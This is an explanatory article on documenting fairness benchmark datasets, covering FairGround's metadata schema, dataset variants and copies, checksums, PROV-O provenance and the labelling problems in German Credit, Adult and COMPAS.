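# Metadata for fairness benchmark datasets: what to record and how to audit with it

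## What a dataset record is and why fairness research needs one

A dataset record is a short, structured description of a dataset, with labelled fields for facts such as who made it, which years and places it describes, what a model should predict from it, and its terms of use. Such records are useful throughout machine learning, but they matter most when the data are about people. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether automated decisions treat groups of people differently, and they develop methods to reduce the difference. They usually test those methods on public tables of loan files, census answers or court records. Misunderstanding a single column can make their findings about discrimination meaningless.

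### How a fairness benchmark works

A benchmark is a dataset with an agreed task, on which researchers can compare methods. In a typical fairness benchmark, each row stands for one person. One column is the target variable, which a model has to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. One or more columns are sensitive attributes, which record membership of a socially salient or legally protected group, usually based on sex, race or age. The other columns are ordinary features, such as savings or length of employment. The researcher trains a model on some of the rows, uses it to predict the target for the rest, and compares the results between groups.

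That comparison needs a number, and a common choice is the demographic parity difference. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, the paper that introduced a collection of fairness datasets named FairGround, define it as the highest rate of favourable predictions in any group minus the lowest. Write ŷ = 1 for a favourable prediction and S for the sensitive attribute, and it becomes:

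DPD = (largest value, over all groups g, of Pr(ŷ = 1 | S = g)) − (smallest value, over all groups g, of Pr(ŷ = 1 | S = g))

A value of 0 means every group gets favourable predictions at the same rate, and a value of 1 means everyone in one group gets them and no one in another does. The ten loan applicants below are invented. "Younger" means 25 or under, and 1 is the good outcome in both of the last two columns.

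| Person | Group | Repaid the loan (y) | Model predicts repayment (ŷ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | older | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | older | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | older | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | older | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | older | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | older | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | younger | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | younger | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | younger | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | younger | 0 | 0 |

The model predicts repayment for four of the six older applicants (0.67) and for one of the four younger ones (0.25). The demographic parity difference is 0.67 − 0.25, or about 0.42.

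Part of that gap was in the data before any model touched it. The base rate is the share of people in a group who have the favourable value of the target variable, and here it is 0.67 for the older applicants (four of six repaid) and 0.50 for the younger (two of four). A model that predicted every outcome perfectly would still show a demographic parity difference of 0.17. For this reason researchers often add a second measure, which looks only at people who did repay. Among them the model approves three of four older applicants and one of two younger ones, so the gap in these true positive rates is 0.25. (Simson and colleagues use this formula under the name "equalized odds difference". The usual definition of equalized odds compares false positive rates as well.)

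Both numbers depend on facts that the table cannot supply. Suppose the group column wrongly lists person 2 as older and person 8 as younger. With the groups corrected, the model predicts repayment for three of six older applicants and two of four younger ones, so the demographic parity difference falls from 0.42 to 0, even though the model and its predictions are the same. Two such errors would barely change the difference in a table of a thousand rows, but a code whose meaning differs from its documentation affects every row that contains it.

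Or suppose a researcher wrongly takes a target value of 1 to mean "defaulted". The demographic parity difference stays at 0.42, because swapping the labels doesn't change the size of the gap, but the younger applicants now appear to be the group that the model favours. The second measure now compares the two older and the two younger people with y = 0, and its gap doubles from 0.25 to 0.50.

### Metadata, schema and record

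Facts like these (1 means "repaid", "younger" means 25 or under) are metadata, or data about data. People have long written some of them down in a text file next to the download or a paragraph in a paper, but free-form prose is hard to check and harder to compare across two hundred datasets.

A schema solves that problem by setting in advance the fields everyone has to fill in, with a definition and permitted values for each. In FairGround's schema, the country field takes a three-letter code, so Germany is always DEU, or "n/a" where country does not apply, as with a synthetic dataset. The licence field takes a question mark where the annotators looked for a licence and found none. These conventions matter because a blank cell could mean "does not apply", "nobody knows" or "nobody looked", and a researcher would act differently on each.

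A dataset record is the schema filled in for one dataset. With a few hundred records in the same form, a researcher can find every openly licensed dataset about, say, European borrowers in about a minute, instead of reading a few hundred web pages.

### The survey behind the field's records

Fairness research got its dataset records from *Algorithmic fairness datasets* (2022), a survey in which Fabris, Messina and colleagues set out to find which datasets the field was using and to describe each in the same way. They searched seven conferences and more than twenty specialist workshops, from 2014, when the first workshop on fairness in machine learning took place, to June 2021. Two of the conferences (FAccT and AIES) specialise in the ethics and fairness of computing, and the other five (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, KDD and CVPR) are large meetings in machine learning, data mining and computer vision.

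Within it they kept articles whose titles contained one of a few strings, such as "fair", "bias", "discriminat" or "parit". Two of the authors then removed papers that used the words in another sense, such as work on correcting for the distribution of poses in photographs, which left 558 articles.

From these they listed every dataset that researchers had used to train or test an algorithm, or had audited in depth. They excluded ready-made word embeddings (numerical representations of words), simulated toy data that only one article used, minor background statistics, and datasets they could find almost nothing about. The last exclusion matters a little because it removes the worst-documented cases from a study of poor documentation, but Fabris and colleagues report that it was very rare. For each of the remaining 226 datasets, they read the articles, followed the references and searched the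 web. They also wrote to the creators and to people who knew the data well, and 79 of them sent corrections or comments.

The counts are very uneven. Adult, which contains answers to a 1994 US census survey and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, appears in 118 articles, about a fifth of the total. COMPAS, which appears in 81, contains the criminal records and risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and comes from an outside audit of a commercial risk-assessment tool for racial bias. German Credit, a set of loans from a German bank, appears in 35. Six more datasets appear in at least ten articles: Communities and Crime (26), Bank Marketing (19), Law School (17), the celebrity photographs of CelebA (16), the film-recommendation data of MovieLens (14), and Credit Card Default (11). Over 100 of the 226 datasets appear in only one article, partly because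 some of them are not public.

Fabris and colleagues attribute the popularity of the top three datasets to their early use in influential papers, after which every new method had to be tested on them to be comparable with older ones. They credit the three with containing data from real human processes, sensitive attributes, and base rates that differ between groups, which gives fairness methods a disparity to address. But they also criticise the datasets for their age, artificial tasks, noise and serious coding mistakes, and advise scepticism towards any broad claim about the real world that rests on them.

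The title search will have missed fairness papers with less obvious titles, and the count covers only about the field's first seven years, ending in mid-2021. The pattern seems to have lasted. Simson and colleagues (2025) still describe a literature that relies on a narrow set of benchmarks, and they name the same three.

### Documentation debt

Fabris and colleagues call the condition they found documentation debt. In *Tackling Documentation Debt* (2022), the conference version of the survey, Fabris, Messina and colleagues trace the term to "technical debt", which programmers build up when they put speed ahead of quality and have to fix the shortcuts later. In 2021 Bender and colleagues applied the idea to training sets that were undocumented and had grown too large to document afterwards. Fabris and colleagues extended it to all the datasets that a research community uses and split it into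 two parts.

Opacity is poor documentation of a single dataset. A clear example is Arrhythmia, a public table of medical data with 451 rows and 280 columns in FairGround's version. It comes with a description of its features but no information about who collected the data, why they collected it or who the subjects were. Fairness researchers still use its sex column, though they have no way to judge whom the results might apply to.

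Sparsity means that good information exists but does not reach the people who need it. BUPT Faces is a set of face photographs with race labels. Its creators described it as the second such resource, but at least four others were already available, including UTKFace and Diversity in Faces. Researchers had no single place to look them up.

Opacity and sparsity need different remedies. Opacity ends when someone finds the missing facts and writes them down, but sparsity can persist for years afterward. The German Credit dataset has had both problems.

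German Credit holds 1,000 loans that a regional bank in southern Germany granted between 1973 and 1975. The target variable records whether the borrower paid every instalment on time. Researchers know the dataset mainly from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive that has carried it since 1994 with a code table that contains many errors. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a report correcting the errors and deposited a repaired version, South German Credit, in the same archive. Yet Fabris and colleagues list eight articles from 2020 and 2021 that still used sex as a sensitive attribute, although Grömping had shown that it cannot be reliably recovered from the data.

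The correct facts were free to read in the same archive as the wrong ones, but at least eight groups of authors, and their reviewers, missed them. This is the strongest reason for keeping records in a common form and place, and it makes German Credit a good test for any schema. A useful record would have to keep a hurried researcher from making the same mistake.

### From datasheets to FairGround

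Several groups had proposed ways of documenting data before the survey by Fabris and colleagues, which compares three from 2018. Data statements, by Bender and Friedman, describe text and speech datasets in prose, including the variety of language in the data and the demographics of the speakers. Datasheets, by Gebru and colleagues, suit any kind of dataset and answer more than fifty questions about motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Nutrition labels, by Holland and colleagues, show quantitatively how the values of each variable are distributed and how variables vary together.

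These formats complement one another. A datasheet for German Credit can record that the bank had already approved every applicant in the file, which no table of distributions would show. A nutrition label can show at a glance that one code in a column is suspiciously rare, a detail the datasheet's writer might leave out.

Fabris and colleagues wrote a datasheet and a nutrition label for each of their top three datasets, but judged that doing the same for the other 223 would take too much labour. So they devised the data brief, a record of ten fields. It covers the dataset's purpose, its features (especially the sensitive ones), the labelling procedure and the machine-learning task its creators intended, if any. It also gives the domain the data come from, such as radiology, and the fairness tasks that researchers have studied on the dataset. A brief has much less depth than a datasheet, but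 one team could write 226 of them, and other people can search the collection.

Simson and colleagues, including Fabris, built FairGround from the 37 tabular datasets in the survey that researchers had used for fair classification, plus Folktables, a newer family of US census datasets designed to replace Adult. They removed datasets they could not obtain, reconstruct or fit to the task. Where several files shared a name, they gave each distinct file its own record. The result is 44 datasets. Two of the authors, with help from research assistants, filled in the fields by hand, and a third author checked a random subset. Because many of the datasets have more than one sensitive attribute, Simson and colleagues count scenarios, each combining one dataset with one choice of sensitive attribute or attributes. The 44 datasets yield 136 scenarios, and they found that the ranking of methods for reducing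 bias changes from one scenario to the next.

FairGround's schema has 35 fields that a person fills in, and software computes 27 further properties, such as base rates, from the data. A data brief describes a dataset for human readers. The FairGround fields also contain what a program needs to use it, including where to download the file, which column is the target and which target value is good for the person concerned. That last field would have prevented the reversed reading of the ten loan applicants above.

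Simson and colleagues built the list for tables and classification tasks, so a collection of face photographs would need more fields. The list has no field for consent. It puts the labelling procedure in a free-text description along with the purpose, whereas Croissant, a machine-readable metadata format, has an extension with separate fields for collection and annotation. The list is still a workable starting point, and its fields fall into seven groups by the question each group answers.

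| Field group | FairGround fields | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and source | `new_dataset_id`, `dataset_name`, `base_dataset_name`, `dataset_aliases`, `dataset_variant_id`, `dataset_variant_description`, `affiliation`, `citation`, `main_url`, `related_urls` | Exactly which file is this, and who made it? |
| Purpose and domain | `description_public`, `notes_public`, `domain_class_main`, `domain_class_multi`, `domain_freetext` | Why does the dataset exist, and how did its labels come about? |
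| Prediction task | `typical_col_features`, `typical_col_target`, `target_lvl_good`, `target_lvl_bad` | What does a model predict, and which answer is good for the person? |
| Time and place | `years_data`, `year_last_updated`, `country`, `continent` | Whose lives do the data describe, and when? |
| Licence and access | `license`, `is_accessible`, `download_url`, `custom_download` | Who may use the data, and how do they get them? |
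| Sensitive attributes | `sensitive_attributes`, `typical_col_sensitive` | Which groups can a researcher compare, and which columns encode them? |
| File and size | `filename_raw`, `format`, `colnames`, `processing`, `sample_size`, `dataset_size` | How does a program read the file, and how large is it? |

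## Identifying the dataset: versions, copies and sources

Researchers usually refer to a dataset by name, but one name often covers several files. For example, the UCI archive offers four files for Bank Marketing, a popular benchmark about a Portuguese bank's telephone sales, and Simson and colleagues record them as four datasets.

| Name in FairGround | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 4,521 | 17 |
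| Bank (full) | 45,211 | 17 |
| Bank (additional) | 4,119 | 21 |
| Bank (additional + full) | 41,188 | 21 |

Each small Bank Marketing file has a tenth as many rows as the large file with the same number of columns. Two papers could both report results on "Bank Marketing" even though one used eleven times as many rows as the other. The files are easy to confuse because software packages give different ones the same name. In FairGround, "Bank" has 4,521 rows. *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification* (Hirzel and Feffer, 2023) presents Python functions that fetch 20 fairness datasets, and its "bank" has 45,211 rows.

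COMPAS has the same problem. FairGround includes three COMPAS files from ProPublica, the news organisation that carried out the audit: a general one (11,757 rows), one on reoffending within two years (6,172) and one on violent reoffending within two years (4,743). Simson and colleagues left out four others. They excluded an unofficial Kaggle version used by a paper in their survey, and two files that had each appeared in a single paper, because they couldn't tell how the processing differed from ProPublica's. The fourth was a file of raw scores that ProPublica's own analysis did not use. Hirzel and Feffer's violent-reoffending file has 4,020 rows, 723 fewer than FairGround's. A filter that only one of the tools applies would explain the gap, but the counts alone can't confirm this.

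Some evidence suggests that variants of a dataset behave like different benchmarks. Simson and colleagues wanted a set of scenarios on which methods for reducing bias give dissimilar results. They measured how much each method changed the accuracy and fairness scores of an ordinary logistic regression. Then they added scenarios one at a time, as long as the changes on the new scenario had a negative average correlation with those on the scenarios already in the set. The final 22 include all three COMPAS files, both versions of Communities and Crime, and three of the four German Credit files, which would be surprising if variants were interchangeable. This evidence is indirect because the correlations were averaged over the whole set and the scenarios also differ in their sensitive attributes.

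### The identifying fields, in order

**Unique identifier** (`new_dataset_id`). This is a short label, usually based on the name, that belongs to exactly one file, such as `german_credit_numeric`. A DOI, the permanent identifier that archives give to papers and datasets, is not a substitute because it identifies an archive entry, and one dataset can have several entries. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) and *Census Income* (1996) have different DOIs, and only *Adult* lists Barry Becker as a creator alongside Ronny Kohavi, but both have the same donation date, 48,842 rows, and the same file names and sizes.

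All variants of a dataset share a **base name** (`base_dataset_name`), so a search for "COMPAS" finds all three files. A separate field, `dataset_name`, holds each file's common name, which must be unique.

The **aliases** field (`dataset_aliases`) records a dataset's other names, such as "Census Income" for Adult. Aliases need checking because some lead to the wrong data. For example, OpenML, a platform where users share datasets for machine-learning experiments, has an entry called `us_crime` that contains Redmond's *Communities and Crime* (2009), but its `communities-and-crime` entry gives as its source the unnormalised version, a different UCI dataset (Redmond's *communities-and-crime* (2011)).

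**Variant and its description** (`dataset_variant_id`, `dataset_variant_description`). Annotators fill in the description only when a dataset has more than one variant. It should explain how the variants differ, in enough detail for a reader to choose between files. For example, "All categories recoded as numbers, with added 0/1 columns" is detailed enough, but "Numeric version" is not.

The **creators' affiliation** (`affiliation`) is their institution, according to their reports, articles or official web pages. For Adult, it is Silicon Graphics, the computer company where Becker worked. The dataset's publisher may be someone else.

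**Main page and download address** (`main_url`, `download_url`). The main page describes the dataset, and the download address leads to the file itself. A record needs both because one page can serve several files, as Bank Marketing's page serves four. Addresses also change. The UCI page for German Credit has different addresses in documentation from 2019 and 2024, so the entry's DOI is worth recording too.

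The **file name** field (`filename_raw`) records the file's name on the server or inside a ZIP archive. The German Credit page has both `german.data` and `german.data-numeric`, whose names differ only in the suffix.

**Row and column counts.** In FairGround, an annotator enters a rough figure in `sample_size`, and the software computes exact counts before and after it transforms the data. A record should specify whether its counts were taken before or after transformation and whether the columns include the target. Adult has 14 features at UCI and 15 columns in FairGround because FairGround counts the target.

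**Last update** (`year_last_updated`) is the year of the last known change to the file. For resources that are still growing, such as the US government's mortgage application data (HMDA), the value is "present". The field doesn't show what period the data cover. For example, `german.data` was last updated in 1994, about twenty years after the bank granted the loans.

### Checksums

Two files can have the same numbers of rows and columns but different contents, so a record also needs a checksum, which FairGround's fields don't include. A checksum is a short code computed from every byte of a file. The widely used SHA-256 algorithm produces a 64-character code, which changes completely if one digit of one borrower's age changes. On Linux, `sha256sum german.data` prints the code, and a later user can run the same command on their own copy and compare the results.

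MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) strongly recommends a checksum for every file in a versioned dataset. The record should also name the algorithm that produced each checksum. The specification's opening example has 32-character values, the length of an MD5 checksum, in its `sha256` property. A program that compared one of these values with a real SHA-256 checksum would reject a good file.

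A checksum can show that two files differ, but not how they differ or which is right. Checksums can also differ when the data are the same, for example when a table is saved with different line endings. Compressing the same file again can change a ZIP archive's checksum, so it is safer to compute the checksum from the unzipped file. For data that are still changing, such as a file updated every hour, MLCommons advises leaving out the checksum until the file is final.

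### The chain of derivation

Where two files differ, a user needs to know how one became the other. Provenance is the list of steps between the original source and the file in use. Croissant bases its provenance information on PROV-O, a vocabulary for describing where things come from, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. PROV-O has three main classes. An entity is a thing, such as a data file. An activity, such as a recoding, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program responsible for an activity or entity. A source is therefore an entity, and standard properties link it to anything made from it.

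German Credit's numeric file makes a simple example. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), Professor Hofmann provided the original file with symbolic codes. Strathclyde University then produced a numeric file for algorithms that can't use categories, adding several indicator variables (columns of 0s and 1s that mark whether a category applies). In PROV-O that becomes:

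```
:german_data     a prov:Entity ;
                 prov:wasAttributedTo   :hofmann .

:recoding        a prov:Activity ;
                 prov:used              :german_data ;
                 prov:wasAssociatedWith :strathclyde .

:german_numeric  a prov:Entity ;
                 prov:wasGeneratedBy    :recoding ;
                 prov:wasDerivedFrom    :german_data .

:hofmann         a prov:Person .
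:strathclyde     a prov:Organization .
```

The code records that Strathclyde carried out the recoding, which used Hofmann's file and produced the numeric file. `prov:Person` and `prov:Organization` are kinds of agent. A program can follow the `prov:wasDerivedFrom` links backwards from any file and, if it reaches `german_data`, warn the user that the file may have inherited the errors in the 1994 code table.

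The corrected dataset belongs on a separate branch. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) names Open Data LMU, the data archive of the University of Munich, as the basis of the correction. If an annotator recorded the corrected file as derived from `german.data`, that warning would appear for the only file it doesn't apply to.

### A check on the row counts

Comparing row counts is the cheapest way to test an identity record. The table sets FairGround's counts beside those in the UCI archive.

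| Dataset | Rows in FairGround | Rows at UCI | Missing from FairGround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,560 | 48,842 | 16,282 |
| Arrhythmia | 451 | 452 | 1 |
| Communities | 1,993 | 1,994 | 1 |
| Communities (unnormalised) | 2,214 | 2,215 | 1 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The UCI figures for the middle three come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's pages for *Arrhythmia* (1997), *Communities and Crime* (2009) and *Communities and Crime Unnormalized* (2011). The Arrhythmia page also lists the number of patients in each of its 16 diagnostic classes, and these add up to 452, so the mistake is unlikely to be UCI's.

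Adult's gap is large because FairGround's figure appears to cover only the training file. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *uci census codebook*, the donors split the data at random into a training file of 32,561 rows and a test file of 16,281. FairGround's figure is one row short of the training file, the same gap as for the other three.

Filtering is unlikely to remove exactly one row from each of these four files, which come from three different datasets. More likely, the software read the first line of each file as a header. pandas, the Python library that FairGround uses to process data, treats the first line of a table as column names by default. If the program then replaces those names with the correct ones from the `colnames` field, the table looks normal but the first person's row is missing. This would also explain why FairGround has sensible column names for these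 datasets, such as `race` in Adult and `sex` in Arrhythmia. The problem doesn't affect every dataset, since German Credit keeps all 1,000 rows.

This explanation is still a guess, but you can test it in about a minute by comparing the first few lines of `adult.data` with the first few rows that the package loads. If the package's table begins with the file's second line, the explanation is right. One lost row among 32,561 won't noticeably change any fairness measure. The missing test file matters more, since another researcher may well have used it.

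Other fairness tools contain different versions of Adult. Fairlearn loads all 48,842 rows, while fairmodels' *Adult dataset* has only the 32,561 training rows. The mlr3fairness documentation lists 30,178 training rows and 15,315 test rows, after the removal of rows with no work class or occupation. OpenML's *adult* (2022), uploaded by one user, combines the training and test files and leaves out 52 duplicates. These choices affect quantities that fairness researchers study, such as the base rate. According to the codebook, 23.93% of people in the full data earn more than $50,000, but dropping the rows with unknown values raises that share to 24.78%.

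Copies of a dataset can also differ in their columns. The two-year COMPAS data in Responsibly, another Python toolkit, has 6,172 rows, as FairGround's does, but 56 columns instead of 53 (Responsibly's *Datasets*). fairml's *Communities and Crime Data Set* has 1,969 rows and 104 columns, while FairGround's version has 1,993 rows and 128 columns.

### What copies lose

The files compared so far have known origins. A dataset's origin is harder to trace once people copy it to sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a dataset. The examples below show how information gets lost in copying, though individual cases can't show how often this happens.

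One Kaggle version of German Credit, which the data site Baselight mirrors (Baselight's *German Credit Risk*), comes with a frank description. The uploader found the original codes "almost impossible to understand" and wrote a script to turn them into readable words. The script dropped several columns that the uploader thought unimportant or whose descriptions were unclear. A later upload, OpenML's *German-Credit-Risk* (2022), opens its description with the same sentence about the original data, so it almost certainly came from Kaggle. But it gives its source only as "UCI". Anyone who trusted that line would blame UCI for the missing columns. (The upload also has a different licence from UCI's.)

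This copy lacks the target variable too. OpenML lists ten columns, including a row number, and none records whether the borrower repaid. It also shows 394 missing values for the checking account. In the original file, exactly 394 borrowers have the code that the 1994 code table explains as "no checking account". That explanation is one of the errors Grömping corrected. The code marks people whose account held at least 200 Deutschmarks or received a regular salary, so anyone who reads the missing values as "no account" mistakes a favourable fact about the borrower for an unfavourable one.

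The copies also have a `Sex` column, with values of male and female. Grömping's report established that the information behind this column is unreliable, but nothing in the column would make a user suspect that. The column has spread through further copies. *Modified German Credit data dataset*, which documents a data file in the statistical programming language R, gives a Kaggle page as the source and UCI as the original, and describes sex as the protected group. That chain is complete, so a careful reader could follow it back. The loader in AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, drops the original `personal_status` column by default and uses a `sex` column in its place. DataResponsibly's *GermanCreditDataset* loads its data from a copy on GitHub, although it also links to the UCI page. None of these users would receive a correction made at UCI.

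Copies of a dataset can also omit its creators' names. In December 2024, the data catalogue of TIB, Germany's national library of science and technology, gained three entries for German Credit, each with its own DOI. The listed authors are Rajapakshaa, Bergmeira and Buntine (2024) for *German dataset*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) for *German*, and Dua and Graff (2024) for *German credit risk dataset*. None of the entries lists Hofmann. A common citation for the entire UCI archive names Dua and Graff, and the people in the other two entries appear to be authors of papers that used the data. The extra "a" at the end of "Rajapakshaa" and "Bergmeira" is probably an affiliation mark from a paper's title page, which suggests that software filled in these entries.

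Copies can be better documented than this. *Processed German Credit Data* (2024), on the research archive Zenodo, has a version number, a link to the UCI entry and an MD5 checksum. Its description lacks only an explanation of how the data were processed.

### The identity fields for German Credit

The table fills in the fields for the four variants in FairGround. A question mark means the value still has to be found. The table gives DOIs where a real record would give full web addresses.

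| Field | Original | Numeric | Corrected | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `new_dataset_id` | `german_credit` | `german_credit_numeric` | `south_german_credit` | `german_credit_onehot` |
| `base_dataset_name` | German Credit | German Credit | German Credit | German Credit |
| `dataset_aliases` | Statlog (German Credit Data); creditg | ? | South German Credit | ? |
| `dataset_variant_id` | original | numeric | corrected | onehot |
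| `dataset_variant_description` | Symbolic codes; the code table has severe errors | Recoded as numbers, with added 0/1 columns | Repaired codes and background information | A 0/1 column for each category |
| `affiliation` | University of Hamburg | University of Hamburg; Strathclyde University (recoding) | Beuth University of Applied Sciences Berlin | University of Hamburg; ? (encoding) |
| `main_url` | 10.24432/C5NC77 | 10.24432/C5NC77 | 10.24432/C5X89F | ? |
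| `filename_raw` | `german.data` | `german.data-numeric` | inside `SouthGermanCredit.zip` | ? |
| Rows × columns | 1,000 × 21 | 1,000 × 25 | 1,000 × 21 | 1,000 × 65 |
| `year_last_updated` | 1994 | 1994 | 2019 | ? |
| Derived from | Loan records of a bank in southern Germany | `german.data` | Open Data LMU | Probably `german.data` |
| SHA-256 | Compute from the file | Compute from the file | Compute from the file | Compute from the file |

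Hofmann's affiliation comes from a copy of the original documentation, GREYC's *Description of the German credit dataset*. The corrected file's affiliation is the university that published Grömping's report.

The one-hot column has the most question marks. Simson and colleagues credit the data to Hofmann, but their paper doesn't name the person who encoded the file. The file may come from a code repository, because it has the Apache License, which is normally for software, whereas UCI's versions have a Creative Commons licence. A search for its source could start with the download address in the FairGround package.

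UCI has a second entry for the corrected variant, dating from 2020, with the DOI 10.24432/C5QG88. The documentation of an R version of the data, *South German Credit Data*, cites this entry, while FairGround cites the 2019 one. Comparing checksums would show whether the two entries' data files are identical. If they are, the second DOI belongs in `related_urls`, and if not, the 2020 entry needs its own record.

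The original and corrected German Credit files both have 1,000 rows and 21 columns, so the row-count check that revealed one missing patient in Arrhythmia doesn't distinguish them. Auditors need the file name, checksum and chain of derivation to tell them apart. Looking at the values also helps, because the original has symbolic codes where the corrected file has whole numbers.

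## Recording purpose, prediction target and labelling procedure

After identifying exactly which file a record describes, the annotator records why someone made the dataset, what a model should predict from it, and where the labels came from. Fairness measures are calculated as if the labels were correct. In the invented loan example, the gap in true positive rates counts only people with y = 1, so it is only as reliable as the process that assigned that label.

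### The description field

Data briefs (Fabris and colleagues) and FairGround (Simson and colleagues) both describe a dataset's purpose, features, labelling procedure and envisioned machine-learning task in one free-text field, which they define in the same way. FairGround calls this field `description_public`. The labelling part covers every annotated attribute, especially the sensitive ones, not only the target.

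The three most popular datasets were created for different purposes. Adult's creators wanted to benchmark learning algorithms on socially relevant data, ProPublica compiled the COMPAS files to audit one commercial tool, and German Credit came out of a study of computer-assisted lending at one bank. None was created to test methods for fair classification. A reader of a data brief can compare the envisioned task with the list of fairness tasks. FairGround has no such list, so the natural place to record a mismatch is `notes_public`, which takes comments on a combination of dataset and task.

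Both definitions allow a purpose "as stated by curators or inferred from context", but a reader needs to know which it was. In the Arrhythmia brief, for example, Fabris and colleagues report that the earliest work to mention the dataset, from 1997, presents a machine-learning approach to diagnosing arrhythmia, which they say "presumably motivated its collection". "Presumably" marks the purpose as inferred, but a program can't search for it, and the next person to shorten the text will probably delete it. A small extra field, here named `purpose_basis`, would record the distinction. Neither format has this field, and it needs only four values.

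| Value | When to use it | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| `stated` | The creators wrote the purpose down | Their words, and where they appear |
| `reported` | Someone else gives the purpose | Who, and where |
| `inferred` | The annotator worked it out | The clue, such as Arrhythmia's 1997 article |
| `unknown` | The annotator looked and found nothing | Where they looked |

The labelling procedure needs the same treatment. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a study of how social computing researchers describe their human-labelled training data, includes the rule that if a paper contains only the words "we annotated", the reader should assume its authors were the annotators. This guess is sensible, but the record should mark it as `inferred`.

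Three more fields record the dataset's domain. `domain_class_main` takes one value from a fixed list, which Fabris and colleagues adapted from the subject categories of Scimago, a journal-ranking site. `domain_class_multi` allows several values, and `domain_freetext` takes a word or two of the annotator's own. Under the definition, the domain can be either the field that uses the data or the field that studies the process behind them. These can differ: Adult is used mostly by computer scientists, but its brief lists economics. The field that studies the process is more useful for fairness work, but annotators should apply whichever reading they choose consistently across the collection.

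### Which column, which value, and good for whom

Four fields record the description in a form a program can use. One, `typical_col_target`, names the column to predict. Another, `typical_col_features`, lists the columns to predict it from or, with a minus sign before each name, the columns to leave out. Leaving columns out can be essential. For example, ProPublica's two-year COMPAS file has columns describing each person's new charge that are filled in only for people who were charged again, so a model could predict the target by checking whether they are empty.

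`target_lvl_good` and `target_lvl_bad` hold the desirable and undesirable target values. Simson and colleagues define desirable as good for any person affected by a system built with the data. They had to specify this because an organisation and the people it deals with may disagree about which outcome is desirable. UCI's documentation for German Credit assigns a cost of 5 to accepting a bad borrower and 1 to rejecting a good one. Those are the bank's costs, and for a good borrower the refusal is the worse mistake.

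`target_lvl_good` describes a good outcome, but a prediction of that outcome isn't always good for the person it's about. In Bank Marketing, a model predicts whether a customer will subscribe to a term deposit. A "yes" is good for the bank, but the customer may get only a phone call from it. In Arrhythmia, a cardiologist sorted patients into 16 classes, one of which means no arrhythmia. Having no arrhythmia is the good outcome, but a sick patient whom the model classes as healthy may go untreated, and the demographic parity difference would count that prediction as favourable. Where the good outcome is not a good prediction to receive, the annotator should explain why in `notes_public`.

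If an annotator leaves the desirable value empty, FairGround's software can instead split the target into majority and minority values. It will still produce a demographic parity difference, but that number will measure how evenly a model predicts the most common value across groups, which may have nothing to do with fairness.

### Adult: a threshold somebody picked

People in the Adult dataset reported their incomes to trained Census Bureau interviewers. The dataset's creators kept only whether each income was above $50,000 a year, a threshold that Fabris and colleagues call arbitrary.

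*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) shows where Adult's $50,000 threshold falls in the US income distribution. In 1994, the median income was $26,000, and $50,000 was the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A program that predicted "below $50,000" for every woman in the country would have been right about 89% of the time without learning anything from the data. A logistic regression trained on Adult is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women. Models often do worse on disadvantaged groups, so Adult is an odd choice for studying accuracy gaps, largely because of its threshold.

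Testing other thresholds requires actual incomes, which the UCI file lacks. Ding and colleagues traced the data to a supplement of the Current Population Survey and rebuilt a slightly larger version, with 49,531 rows and each person's income. They then created datasets with thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000 and trained gradient-boosted decision trees on each. Accuracy, the demographic parity gap and the gap in true positive rates all varied substantially with the threshold.

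They also applied three methods for achieving demographic parity: one alters the data before training, one constrains the training, and one adjusts the finished model's predictions. Achieving parity reduced accuracy far more at income thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. Testing a method only at $50,000 can therefore understate how much accuracy it would lose near the middle of the income distribution. With constrained training, the gap in true positive rates between groups grew steadily as the threshold rose. At high thresholds, so few people had the favourable value that the confidence intervals for this gap became too wide to compare the methods.

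*FETA* (2022), which presents methods for training fair neural networks, uses the rebuilt Adult data with an income threshold of $30,000, because experiments by Ding and colleagues indicated that unfairness was most severe around that level. Ding and colleagues kept $50,000 for the main income task in Folktables. The lower threshold makes the test demanding, but the results are not comparable with those measured at $50,000, even though the dataset could accurately be listed as "Adult" in both cases. The target field should therefore include the threshold, who set it and why, not just "income". If the reason is unknown, it should be marked as unknown until someone finds it.

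### COMPAS: arrests recorded as offences

*FairRF* (2026), which presents a search method for fair models, describes the COMPAS task as determining whether a person will recidivate within two years. Fabris and colleagues describe the column more exactly, as recording whether the authorities booked the person into jail for an offence committed within two years after the COMPAS screening. This measures re-arrest, so people who reoffend without being caught count as not having reoffended.

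Suppose two districts each have 100 defendants, 40 of whom reoffend. Police arrest 20 of the 40 in district A and 30 of the 40 in district B, where they patrol more. A label based on arrests gives recidivism rates of 20% and 30%, although the true rates are equal. Now suppose a model correctly predicts who will reoffend and flags those 40 people in each district. Scored against the label, it appears to wrongly flag 20 of the 80 people in A who were not arrested (25%) and 10 of the 70 in B (14%). The model therefore appears unfair to district A, and adjusting it to equalise these error rates would make its predictions of reoffending less accurate.

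Bao and colleagues (2021), as reported by Fabris and colleagues, argue that the features have the same weakness as the label, since a defendant's criminal history is also a history of arrests, and policing may be racially biased. They advise against using COMPAS to demonstrate new fairness methods at all, because results taken out of context can mislead and can enter the public debate about criminal justice. They suggest well-designed simulations instead. Fabris and colleagues are slightly less critical of the dataset, which did a great deal to draw attention to the subject, but they share the worry about its use as an all-purpose benchmark.

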